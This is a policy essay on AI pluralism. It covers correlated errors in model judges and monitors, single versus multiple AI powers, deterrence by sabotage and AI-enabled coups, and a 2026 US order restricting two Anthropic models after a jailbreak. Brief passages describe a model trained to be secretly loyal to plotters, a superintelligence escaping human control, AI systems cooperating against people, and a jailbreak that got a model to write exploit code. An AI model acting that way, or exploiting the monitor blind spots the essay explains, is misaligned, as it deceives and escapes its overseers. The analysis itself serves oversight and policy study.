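Developers increasingly use models to grade answers, filter training data and monitor other models. A checker is useful only if it is right when the other model is wrong. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. They also underrated more accurate models, because a judge can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

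A model used to judge another company's models may still favour those similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. One large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which has definite answers, the Llama model scored higher, by 51 per cent to 41. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

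Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the problem into two parts. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

One study tested 15 open-weight models from five families by reading each model's verdicts on claims from its internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 9.8 per cent. With another way of reading the verdicts, it was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9 per cent compared with 8.4 per cent.

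The formula explains why diversity helped so little. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false claims. If a checker from the same family has the same error rate and ρ is 0.36, both will accept 4.2 per cent of false claims. A checker from another family, with ρ at 0.26, would do no better if its own error rate were 15 per cent. The extra independence makes up for only about five percentage points of accuracy, so a developer should not choose a much weaker checker just because it comes from another company or country.

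Adding more checkers has limits too. Gorbett and colleagues cite a study in which a panel of nine frontier models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information. Choosing the checkers for diversity may not help much either. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for diversity with other, equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave the same wrong answer slightly less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

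A tester can detect some shared errors without an answer key. For example, the tester can ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, both have made a mistake. But if both say only that 61 is larger, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. For important decisions, a developer therefore needs some checks that don't depend on another language model, such as running the code, measuring the result or asking an expert.

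### What diversity costs

Each additional system needs its own tests, updates and trained staff. The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems, because n different systems form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five form 10 pairs and 20 form 190. Two agents can each pass their own tests and still misinterpret each other's messages, for instance by taking a loose phrase literally. Testers can't try every pair on every task, so some of these faults will appear only in use.

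A less diverse system is also easier to repair. If a thousand hospitals use the same model, one correction can reach them all, whereas ten models may each need their own investigation and correction. But one bad update can also reach every hospital, so operators of a shared system need to release changes gradually and keep the old version ready.

Using more diverse models can also mean using less accurate ones. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, firms as a group hired the best people when they used each AI developer's latest model. Models picked at random made less similar decisions, but their lower accuracy outweighed that benefit.

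Countries that use separate systems may have less reason to refrain from cyberattacks on each other. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, which Chatham House describes as the work of Russian proxies, targeted Ukraine but caused an estimated $10 billion in damage worldwide, including to Russian-linked organisations. Attackers who share systems with their targets risk harming their own side in this way. Chatham House expects some of the resulting restraint to fade as countries separate their technology, and warns that their AI stacks could become incompatible. A country might then be safer from faults that begin abroad but find it harder to borrow a working system when its own fails.

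## Whether several AI powers are safer than one

If AI becomes powerful enough to decide who rules, the number of powers that control it could matter more than the number or variety of models. A single power could end AI races and enforce safety rules everywhere, but nobody outside it could correct its mistakes or resist it.

### The case for one power

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and effectively controls major matters such as taxation and territory. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine, meaning one far better than people at nearly every kind of thinking. A singleton doesn't have to be the only AI developer, since many companies could build AI under it, as they do under a national government.

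Any singleton could solve global coordination problems. In an arms race, it could order every country to stop and enforce the order. It could also require every AI developer to pass the same safety tests, and no developer could avoid them by moving abroad.

Bostrom also fears a slower process, in which competition favours whatever helps a power to grow, even if it makes life worse. Rendall and colleagues similarly warn that states that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do, which could lead to catastrophe even if AI systems follow their instructions. For example, an army that lets AI choose its targets may react faster than one that waits for an officer's approval. Every army might then stop requiring approval, although all would prefer to keep it.

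Two powers would get only part of the benefit, because they could still race or fight each other. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers without a plan for AI could also destabilise an order led by the United States and China. Some might accept Chinese infrastructure on terms that leave them dependent. Others might try to slow AI down, for instance by restricting exports of ASML's lithography machines. A country could also lose jobs to foreign AI, struggle to tax the companies that provide it, and run out of money for welfare.

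### The case for several

Bostrom's main worry about a singleton is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a state is badly run today, rivals may overtake it, other states may intervene, some of its people can leave, and technology and ideas reach it from better-run countries. A bad singleton would face no such outside pressure, and it might use surveillance to prevent opposition forever. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it, but this would depend on its continued goodwill.

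Suppose that each power has an independent 10 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. With one power, there is a 10 per cent chance that everyone lives under tyranny. With five, that chance falls to 0.001 per cent, but the chance that at least one power becomes a tyranny rises to 41 per cent. The chance that all five become tyrannies would be higher if they shared a weakness, such as cheap AI surveillance that made repression easier everywhere.

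Having several AI powers also limits what any one of them can demand. Chatham House expects a more diverse AI market to reduce the leverage of the dominant countries and companies and make industry groupthink less likely. A customer who can change supplier is hard to threaten, and no single developer's values would shape every model. But the same market could make dangerous tools easier to buy. Chatham House compares it to the spyware trade, in which a few countries supply governments that can't build their own, and warns that some AI exporters could use a lack of guardrails as a selling point.

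### Whether attack or defence is easier

If one of five powers is a tyranny, it is a disaster mainly for its own people when defence is easier than attack, but it may be able to harm or conquer the other four when attack is easier.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed shifting the balance from attack towards defence through "defensive acceleration", a strategy of speeding up technologies that protect people without making attacks easier, such as secure software and early detection of new diseases. If defence becomes easy enough, many powers can coexist without a world authority to keep the peace.

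The strategy works only if good defences exist against the worst threats, and defences against a biological attack take far longer to prepare than a software fix. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could help to invent biological weapons, or find the submarines and mobile launchers that carry nuclear missiles. If attack remains easier than defence, each new power is another possible attacker, which strengthens the case for a single authority or strict common rules. But imposing a single authority by force would also be more dangerous, because the states that resisted could do great damage.

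### How far ahead the leader is

A single power could emerge without anyone's agreement if one project gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that gaining this advantage may depend on how far ahead a project is rather than on whether it reaches a certain level of capability first. If capability came in numbered levels, a project at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

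A lead of a few months could grow quickly once AI speeds up research. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI experts gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Suppose that AI research speeds up tenfold at a certain level of capability, and that the leader reaches this level seven months before its rival. By the time the rival gets there, the leader will have made progress that would have taken 70 months, or almost six years, at the old rate. A two-month lead would grow to 20 months by the same measure.

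A rival could narrow the gap by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five can withstand the best-resourced states. Even a large lead might not overcome a rival's nuclear weapons. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a state can cut its launch systems off from outside networks, and that an attempt to disable its arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. The leader could also lose control of its own AI during such rapid progress, and then no country would have the advantage.

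Governments could try to lengthen a lead by merging AI projects. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, examines this option and finds its effect on the race with China unclear. A merger would end competition between Western companies and pool their chips. If this lengthened the American lead, there would be more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American model.

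As long as the leading AI project is only slightly ahead of its rivals, there will be several AI powers, whether or not that is safest. If one project pulls far ahead, the number of rivals matters less than who controls that project and whether anyone can stop it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would threaten to disable the AI project of any state that began to pull ahead. The paper calls this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear states deter an attack by promising to retaliate, but under MAIM a state acts before its rival's project succeeds.

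For this to work, four things have to happen:

1. A state sees that a rival is close to building an AI that could dominate others.
2. It decides that the danger is worse than the risk of attacking.
3. It has some way to disable the project. The options range from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.
4. The rival expects this and holds back, instead of hiding the project or fighting.

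Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated how likely the argument is to hold if the United States leads and China feels threatened. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. These estimates imply four outcomes:

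| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The 17 per cent is the most worrying figure. It includes cases where the United States carries on in better-protected sites and cases where the two countries go to war. Delaney points out that the estimates also depend on one another, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation.

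### Detection

China might not see the danger in time. A breakthrough could come without warning, and Delaney reports that influential people in China are more sceptical than those in America that language models will lead to superintelligence. Some critics think that AI could improve itself to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the process would take months to years in most projections, which would be enough time to act.

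Their main red line is AI research that runs without people. It is hard to say when a developer crosses this line, because AI already does much of the engineering at leading laboratories and its share of the work can grow a little at a time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat can still deter. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no one has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. But such an attack would be sudden and obvious, while a gradual increase in automation gives a rival many chances to go slightly further.

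Detection would also get harder with time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that sabotage can't stop improvements in algorithms and chips, so frontier projects will eventually stop needing huge data centres. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a project that needs a one-gigawatt site today would need about 10 megawatts in two years. That is about four times what the Swiss Apertus run would draw, and much easier to hide. Deterrence could therefore allow more time for safety research, but it probably couldn't stop superintelligence permanently.

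### Escalation

Sabotage could lead to war even if neither side wants one. Rendall and colleagues point out that states can't measure AI as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides in a crisis might expect to win. If AI companies improve their defences against hacking, a worried rival may also have few options left except missiles.

More powers would mean more possible attackers. Delaney argues that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't compete in any other way. Each extra rival also makes it more likely that someone will mistake a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attack it, as with the unilateralist's curse.

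Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even without their proposal. They want states to agree on steps between doing nothing and going to war, so that a small act of sabotage can serve as a warning. This could help if both sides understood the warning the same way. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect states to accept sabotage more readily as they grasp the stakes, which could make attacks more common.

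Critics at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argue that sabotage may be a weak punishment, because a state that gives up its project is certain to lose it, while one that continues loses it only if the sabotage works. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions.

MAIM also conflicts with efforts to prevent theft. It works best if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, and one policy Delaney lists for its supporters is to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Weaker security could help other thieves as well as rival states.

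Deterrence would be more stable if each side could check what the other was doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revised their prisoner's dilemma to include the dangers of racing and doubts about whether racing would bring dominance. A country that races alone now gets 3 points instead of 4, and if both race, each gets 1 instead of 2. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice, but a country still never does worse by racing than by holding back. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 points either way, and if its rival races, it gets 1 point for racing and 0 for holding back.

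Now suppose that the threat of sabotage cuts the value of racing alone to 2 points. If x is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3x and racing is worth 2x + (1 − x), so holding back is better when x is above 50 per cent. The threshold depends on invented numbers, but the threat works only if each country is confident enough that the other will hold back. Inspections could provide that confidence.

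### AI-enabled coups

Rival states can restrain one another abroad and still do little to stop a small group from seizing power at home. A coup normally needs the help of many soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If AI did their work, the plotters would need far fewer people.

Forethought argues that a single Western AI project would make a coup easier. Its leaders could keep the best models for themselves, because no competitor would push them to sell access. They could also train a model to serve them secretly, and fewer outside experts would be able to notice. The project would probably work closely with the government, which would leave fewer independent centres of power. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging the Western projects would be "probably net bad" for these reasons.

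Competition between developers only partly protects against a coup. More companies also give plotters more chances to make a model secretly loyal to them, and only one such model has to end up in control of the army. Power can also concentrate without a coup, for example if AI makes a few people much richer or makes it harder for everyone else to understand what is going on.

### Firms, states and AI systems

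Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how the first project to build human-level AI could become the world's government in practice, if progress after that point were fast enough. A company is the least likely to do this, because its own government has far more force and can take it over, whereas a government project has no higher authority. Other countries could still demand a copy of the model by threatening war or withholding parts needed to make chips. They could do this without building frontier models, so a country that controls part of the chip supply chain can be a check on an AI power.

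A coalition of governments would be harder for outsiders to restrain, since it might control the whole chip supply chain. But it would be harder for one leader to capture, because the other members could object. Forethought has doubts about merging Western projects, but if one project is going to dominate, it tentatively prefers a temporary coalition of democracies, with fixed voting shares so that no member could gain power by rapidly increasing its population.

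Forethought argues that including every country would add little, because going from one ruler to 100 million represented people increases the number by eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. This may be a fair way to count the variety of values in a government, but it is a poor measure of fairness to the billions of people left outside. Forethought would offer them a share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their countries' sovereignty. Without these, outsiders might steal the model or attack.

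The powers could eventually be AI systems themselves. Rendall and colleagues warn that a superintelligence beyond human control could become the dominant power, whichever country built it. Rivalry between states could help it do so. For example, it might offer a weaker government its code and engineering advice in return for protection. Several AI systems might restrain one another, but not if they shared the same faults or found it useful to cooperate against people.

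### More countries or more checks

Foreign rivals mainly limit what a power can do to other countries, while courts, elections and independent inspectors limit what it can do to its own people. If five developers each answer to a different unaccountable leader, they may keep one another from dominating the world, but they offer little protection to the people those leaders rule. A single developer that answers to a legislature, courts and outside inspectors may be safer for its own country's citizens, as long as those checks last.

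Forethought lists checks that a single project could have. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access, and the project could publish its capabilities and risk assessments. The law could also bar it from political lobbying or buying media companies. Forethought considers these checks weaker than competition, because a government can reverse a policy, while a company with rivals has to keep customers to survive.

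A government can also weaken competition by merging companies or making them depend on it. Chatham House uses the term "patriotic tech" for a recent trend of AI companies working more closely with their governments and armed forces. If this continues, the world could have more AI powers but fewer independent centres of power within each country.

Checks within a country can also reassure its rivals. Delaney suggests that the United States could give its models a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and require them to block attempts to build a successor without that rule. Rivals would have little reason to believe this promise unless they could inspect the models, and the United States may not want to accept such a strict limit on itself.

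## How fear of risk and loss of access create new developers

Efforts to contain AI risk could speed up pluralisation. Governments and companies sometimes respond to a dangerous AI capability by limiting who can use it. People who lose access, or fear they might, then have a reason to find or build an alternative. If enough of them succeed, the next restriction covers less of the world's AI, and the original danger becomes harder to control.

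In June 2026 American officials restricted two AI models because they feared cyberattacks, but European politicians reacted mainly to the prospect of losing access. A country may therefore start to build AI in response to restrictions meant to prevent a danger that worries its own government much less than it worries Washington.

### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Mythos was very useful for defence. InfoQ (2026) reports that it had found 23,019 software issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

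At 5.21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. It was the first export control on specific AI models (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

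The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026) reports that a well-known figure had claimed on X two days earlier to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) instead traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

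This probably did not reveal a new danger. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit code. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion. But *The Anthropic episode*, by Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading for much the same reason. Politico reported that senior officials had judged the jailbreak serious at the time. A government can therefore restrict a model because of a suspected capability before anyone has established how much the model adds to what is already available.

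Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block Amazon's technique. It blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and computing power for tests. The Commerce Department let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

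OpenAI's next release raised the same concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, the first such request before a model's launch. OpenAI confirmed that it had limited the preview at the government's request. About 20 companies took part, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reports that foreign customers had to wait. In a statement quoted by the broadcaster DW, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The company released the models widely on 9 July.

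The OpenAI case shows that a government can restrict access without a legal order. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official insisted that OpenAI had never needed permission, because an executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing of AI models. But a voluntary request had the same result as a ban for customers in Berlin or Tokyo.

### Whether the order was aimed at foreigners

Many European politicians saw the order as proof that the United States had a "kill switch" for foreign users of its AI. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues that the order focused on foreigners because of the law the government used.

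US export law restricts the transfer of technology to foreign persons, including those inside the country, but it gives the government no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American model at home. The other available laws are no better suited to this, because emergency economic powers require a threat that comes largely from abroad and the Defense Production Act mainly lets the government direct production. In the 1990s the United States similarly restricted exports of strong encryption but not its use at home. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, which suggests that they did not intend to reserve them for Americans.

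Events in the following weeks fit this account less well. US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and OpenAI limited its preview to the United States, so some foreign users waited longer than Americans, whatever the original intention.

The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) argues that the order was a deliberate strategy to extend American controls on chips to models, partly to stop Chinese developers from distilling Fable 5. Distillation may have worried officials, but Anthropic and Politico both give the jailbreak as the reason for the order.

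The order cut off a French hospital, which gave France a reason to seek alternatives even if the order wasn't aimed at France. The motive affects how long that reason lasts. If the problem is a gap in the law, Congress could fix it by creating a power to recall unsafe models for all users alike. If the policy is to serve Americans first, foreign customers would have a more lasting reason to leave.

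### Reactions in Europe and Asia

The reaction in Europe crossed party lines. Nolan (2026) reports in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug the infrastructure they control. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. The French council wanted Europe to set aside part of its public supercomputers for frontier research.

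The worry predated the order. The EU gets more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. The Oxford professor Sandra Wachter told Nolan that Europeans had "always known, but never really felt" this dependence. The European Parliament had already replaced Google with a French search engine. The French council also cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lost access to American digital services after the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025.

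Wachter does not think Europe should respond by trying to match the most advanced models. Closing the gap may not be worth the cost if European models are only a few percentage points worse, and smaller models use less electricity and can run in smaller data centres. Christakis argues that European banks and hospitals need the restricted models to find flaws in their own systems, so Europe would not be better off without them.

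Several Asian governments had chosen their approach to AI well before the June order. South Korea had announced its sovereign AI plan a year earlier. In February 2026, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance to secure chip supply chains, which already included Japan and South Korea. At a summit in New Delhi that month, delegates discussed a coalition of middle powers. The order can't have caused these decisions, but they show that concern about dependence was already widespread. Chow's report, published in Hong Kong the day after the order, presented it mainly as a sign that Washington was tightening its control over frontier AI.

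Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab warns that unilateral control of this kind could encourage allies to rely less on American AI in the longer term. His prediction is plausible, but it is better tested by checking whether anyone has paid for an alternative.

### Which money came after the order

Most of the European measures that people cite as a response began earlier.

| Measure | When it began | Status |
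|---|---|---|
| InvestAI, an EU plan to raise public and private money for AI | February 2025 | Before the order |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Announced April 2025, proposed 3 June 2026 | Before the order, still a proposal in June |
| European Technological Sovereignty Package, €422 billion over ten years | 3 June 2026 | Before the order, financing unconfirmed in June |
| $3.5 billion funding round for Mistral | Talks reported by 16 June 2026 | Probably under way before the order |
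| Blueprint from the EU's envoy for industrial AI | 30 November 2026 | After the order, recommendations only |

The goal of independence also predated the order. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in September 2025 that "a European AI is crucial for our independence", according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The European Commission's *What is the State of the Union?* lists the Cloud and AI Development Act among the plans from the same speech. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Continent Action Plan delivers major milestones* reports that the EU has also earmarked €1 billion for funding calls to help industry and public bodies adopt AI, but this is part of an existing strategy.

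Spread evenly over ten years, the sovereignty package's $490 billion would come to $49 billion a year, about a sixth of American private investment in AI in 2025, and the money would also cover semiconductors, cloud computing and open-source software. The Commission had not settled who would pay. Under the proposed rules, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard. Cristina Caffarra, who founded a group that campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under pressure from Washington. If she is right, the United States can make it harder for European governments to reduce their dependence on it.

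Mistral's reported funding would cover about one month of Anthropic's computing costs at the rate it spent in the third quarter of 2026. The money could help Mistral stay competitive in Europe, but it would not pay for many attempts to build a frontier model.

The envoy's blueprint is the only measure in the table that clearly came after the order. The envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe, had planned to deliver a full report in March 2027 but brought his advice forward because AI was developing quickly, according to B.T.'s *Europa har 12 til 18 måneder til at komme med i AI-kapløbet* (2026). He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to gain momentum in industrial AI. His recommendations include a European chip design company, European models for research and cybersecurity, and an increase in Europe's share of the world's AI computing power from under 5 per cent to 15 per cent by 2030.

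To triple its share of the world's computing power by 2030, Europe would need six times as much as it has now, even if the world's total only doubled. The Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. Better chips would add computing power to the same buildings, but Europe's competitors would benefit from them too.

A planned €50 billion EU technology fund would rely on private money, and experience with other EU funds gives further reason for doubt. Gupta (2026), in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*, finds that the EU meets its targets when it buys an asset or guarantees a market but misses them when it relies on private money.

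Within six months, the order had changed European politicians' statements far more than their documented spending. Public budgets take longer than six months to change, so the order may still affect spending from 2027 onwards.

### Why sovereignty debates centre on dependence

Governments rarely seek their own AI out of fear of a global catastrophe. Stanford FSI's memo, written with the Carnegie Endowment, finds that debates in middle powers and emerging economies are mainly about dependence, foreign companies extracting value from local data and work, the market power of a few firms, and subordination to larger states. Many participants in these debates see AI-enabled biological attacks or rogue agents as remote. Even when the American government restricted a model because of its dangers, the international reaction was mainly to the restriction rather than the dangers.

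This emphasis is reasonable. A government knows immediately when its hospitals lose a service, and voters know whom to blame. A home-built model helps with such a loss but does nothing to stop a cyberattack made with someone else's model.

A country can also gain more from paying for a backup AI service than from paying for a safety measure that mostly benefits others. Suppose a safety measure costs a country 10 and prevents an expected global loss of 500, of which 1 per cent would fall on that country. The measure is worthwhile for the world, but the country spends 10 to save itself 5. If it instead spends the 10 on a backup AI service and avoids a loss of 20, it keeps the whole benefit.

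Restrictions can also make foreign governments more sceptical of the danger. The French council describes talk of catastrophic risk as a strategy that lets a few large companies keep the most advanced technology and its revenues, and calls the danger "far from reaching scientific consensus". It defends open-weight models for the same reason. Someone who already believes that talk of risk serves these companies is likely to see an American restriction justified by safety as further evidence, especially if officials don't publish their evidence of the danger.

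New developers with these motives may still take precautions, since their customers also want safe products. But they have less reason to give up open release or submit to foreign inspections to guard against a danger they doubt. According to Stanford FSI, this could change if powerful models spread and cause serious harm across borders, such as failures of critical infrastructure.

### Chip controls and China

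Export controls on chips are the longest-running test of the feedback loop. In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports to China of advanced AI chips that combined high computing speed with data links of at least 600 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA then made the H800, the chip used to train DeepSeek V3, with links slow enough to fall below that limit. In October 2023 the United States removed link speed from its criteria, so the rules covered the H800 too. It extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. The Dutch government has also blocked exports of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines to China.

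China wanted its own chips before the export controls. It set targets for self-sufficiency in 2015, and Huawei announced its first Ascend AI chips in 2018. The controls brought this existing programme more customers. Chinese developers had little reason to spend months adapting their software to Ascend when they could buy NVIDIA chips freely, but the risk of losing that supply gave them a strong one. Since then, China Telecom has trained Xing 4 on Ascend chips, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to do the same with V5.

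It is harder to show how much the controls slowed China. China has much less AI computing power than the United States, but it also has much less private investment, so its companies might have bought fewer chips even without the controls.

Smuggling is better evidence, because few people would take the legal risk if they could buy enough chips openly. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up almost 40 per cent of the computing power in Chinese hands at the end of 2025. This shows that the controls left much demand unmet and that many chips got through anyway.

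Chinese chip production has not filled the gap, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind NVIDIA by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. China Telecom has trained a large model on Chinese chips, but this doesn't show that China can make enough of them for all its developers.

The controls have had a much smaller effect on models, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. More efficient designs, distillation, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad helped Chinese developers work around the shortage. Their lag might have been shorter without the controls, but nobody can test this.

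A simple calculation shows when controls of this kind would backfire. Suppose they cut a rival's computing power to a third of what it would otherwise have, but encourage domestic production so that its computing power grows 30 per cent faster each year than it would have done. The rival makes up the loss after

t = log 3 / log 1.3 ≈ 4.2 years

After that it has more computing power than it would have had without the controls, and its supplier is outside American control. With 10 per cent faster growth, the same recovery takes 11.5 years. Huawei's forecast output suggests that China is not yet on a fast growth path, though access to foreign memory or a breakthrough in Chinese memory production could change that.

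American policy has also become less consistent. A former official quoted by Christakis called it "absurd" that the United States let companies export advanced AI chips to China while preventing Canadians from using an American model inside the United States. Renewed sales to China could weaken demand for Ascend chips, but if Chinese buyers think the United States might stop the sales again, they have reason to keep investing in them while buying American chips.

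### Cheaper ways to reduce dependence

A country that fears losing access to foreign models can use open-weight models instead of developing its own. Its companies can download a model and keep a copy that no foreign government can switch off. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on simulated network attacks, became available within five months of the American order. A European bank that wanted a backup for security work could run a Chinese model on its own machines instead of waiting years for a European one.

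Being able to download Moonshot's model reduces the need for new national models, though users still depend on Moonshot for the next version. It also means that restricting a closed American model has less effect on what people can do. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that countries may respond by developing their own frontier models or turning to less restrictive partners.

Some states can bargain for access instead. Stanford FSI expects many to make agreements with foreign suppliers and keep a modest domestic backup, often a cheaper model for local languages. A country has more bargaining power if it controls something its suppliers need, such as Brazil's energy or India's data. But a threat to withhold it may work only once, because suppliers will then look elsewhere.

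The main obstacle is trust. A contract with an American company would not have protected its customers in June, because the company had to obey its government. A data centre in their own country would not have protected them either. The French council points out that hosting an American service in France might help in negotiations but would not stop the United States from shutting it off. An assurance from the US government would have to hold through changes of administration, and Stanford FSI's experts did not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. Some governments may also demand safety commitments in exchange for access.

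Countries that decide to build need skilled people as well as money. Stanford FSI finds that many national projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. The French council complains that, outside a few companies such as Mistral, France has few jobs for people who want to work on frontier models. It hopes the order, which also covered foreign engineers at American companies, will persuade them to move. But those engineers would give up high salaries and much more computing power, and the ban on using the two models lasted less than three weeks.

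Several countries could share the costs by building a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware, separate from the American and Chinese stacks. They would have to agree on common standards and buy together. Each member would have reason to let the others pay, and Stanford FSI expects that Washington might offer individual countries better terms to break up the group.

### What a restriction buys

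A restriction can reduce risk even if it eventually creates new developers. The June order gave Anthropic 18 days to fix a weakness while nobody could use the model. Project Glasswing, a restriction Anthropic chose itself, gave selected defenders about two months with Mythos Preview before the public could use Fable 5. Both benefits came within weeks, while a new national developer would take years to appear.

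Restricting a capability brings less benefit when it is available elsewhere, as Anthropic found in this case, or when the restriction takes the tool away from defenders. Christakis objects to the order's use of nationality as a filter because the order cut off cybersecurity teams in allied countries but did nothing to stop an American criminal with access to another model.

The design of a restriction affects how strongly others react. If US officials had published the evidence behind the order restricting Fable 5, warned allies and set conditions for lifting it, foreign customers would still have lost access for a time, but they could have judged how likely that was to happen again. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* describes security commitments that Anthropic made before the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement.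 Foreign governments had no comparable part in the decision.

### Signs of a strong or weak loop

The loop feeds itself only if each restriction leads, on average, to at least one more. Suppose a restriction prompts n new projects, a share p of them reach a dangerous capability, and each of those leads to r further restrictions. The average number of new restrictions is

R = n × p × r

In an invented example, if each restriction prompts 20 projects, 5 per cent of them succeed, and each success leads to an average of half a new restriction, then R, the number of new restrictions per restriction, is 0.5. The effect fades, and one initial restriction leads to a total of 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2, including itself. If the success rate rises to 15 per cent, R is 1.5 and the process grows. The loop could therefore strengthen even if governments become no more anxious, because as training costs fall, more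 of the projects that each restriction prompts will reach any given capability.

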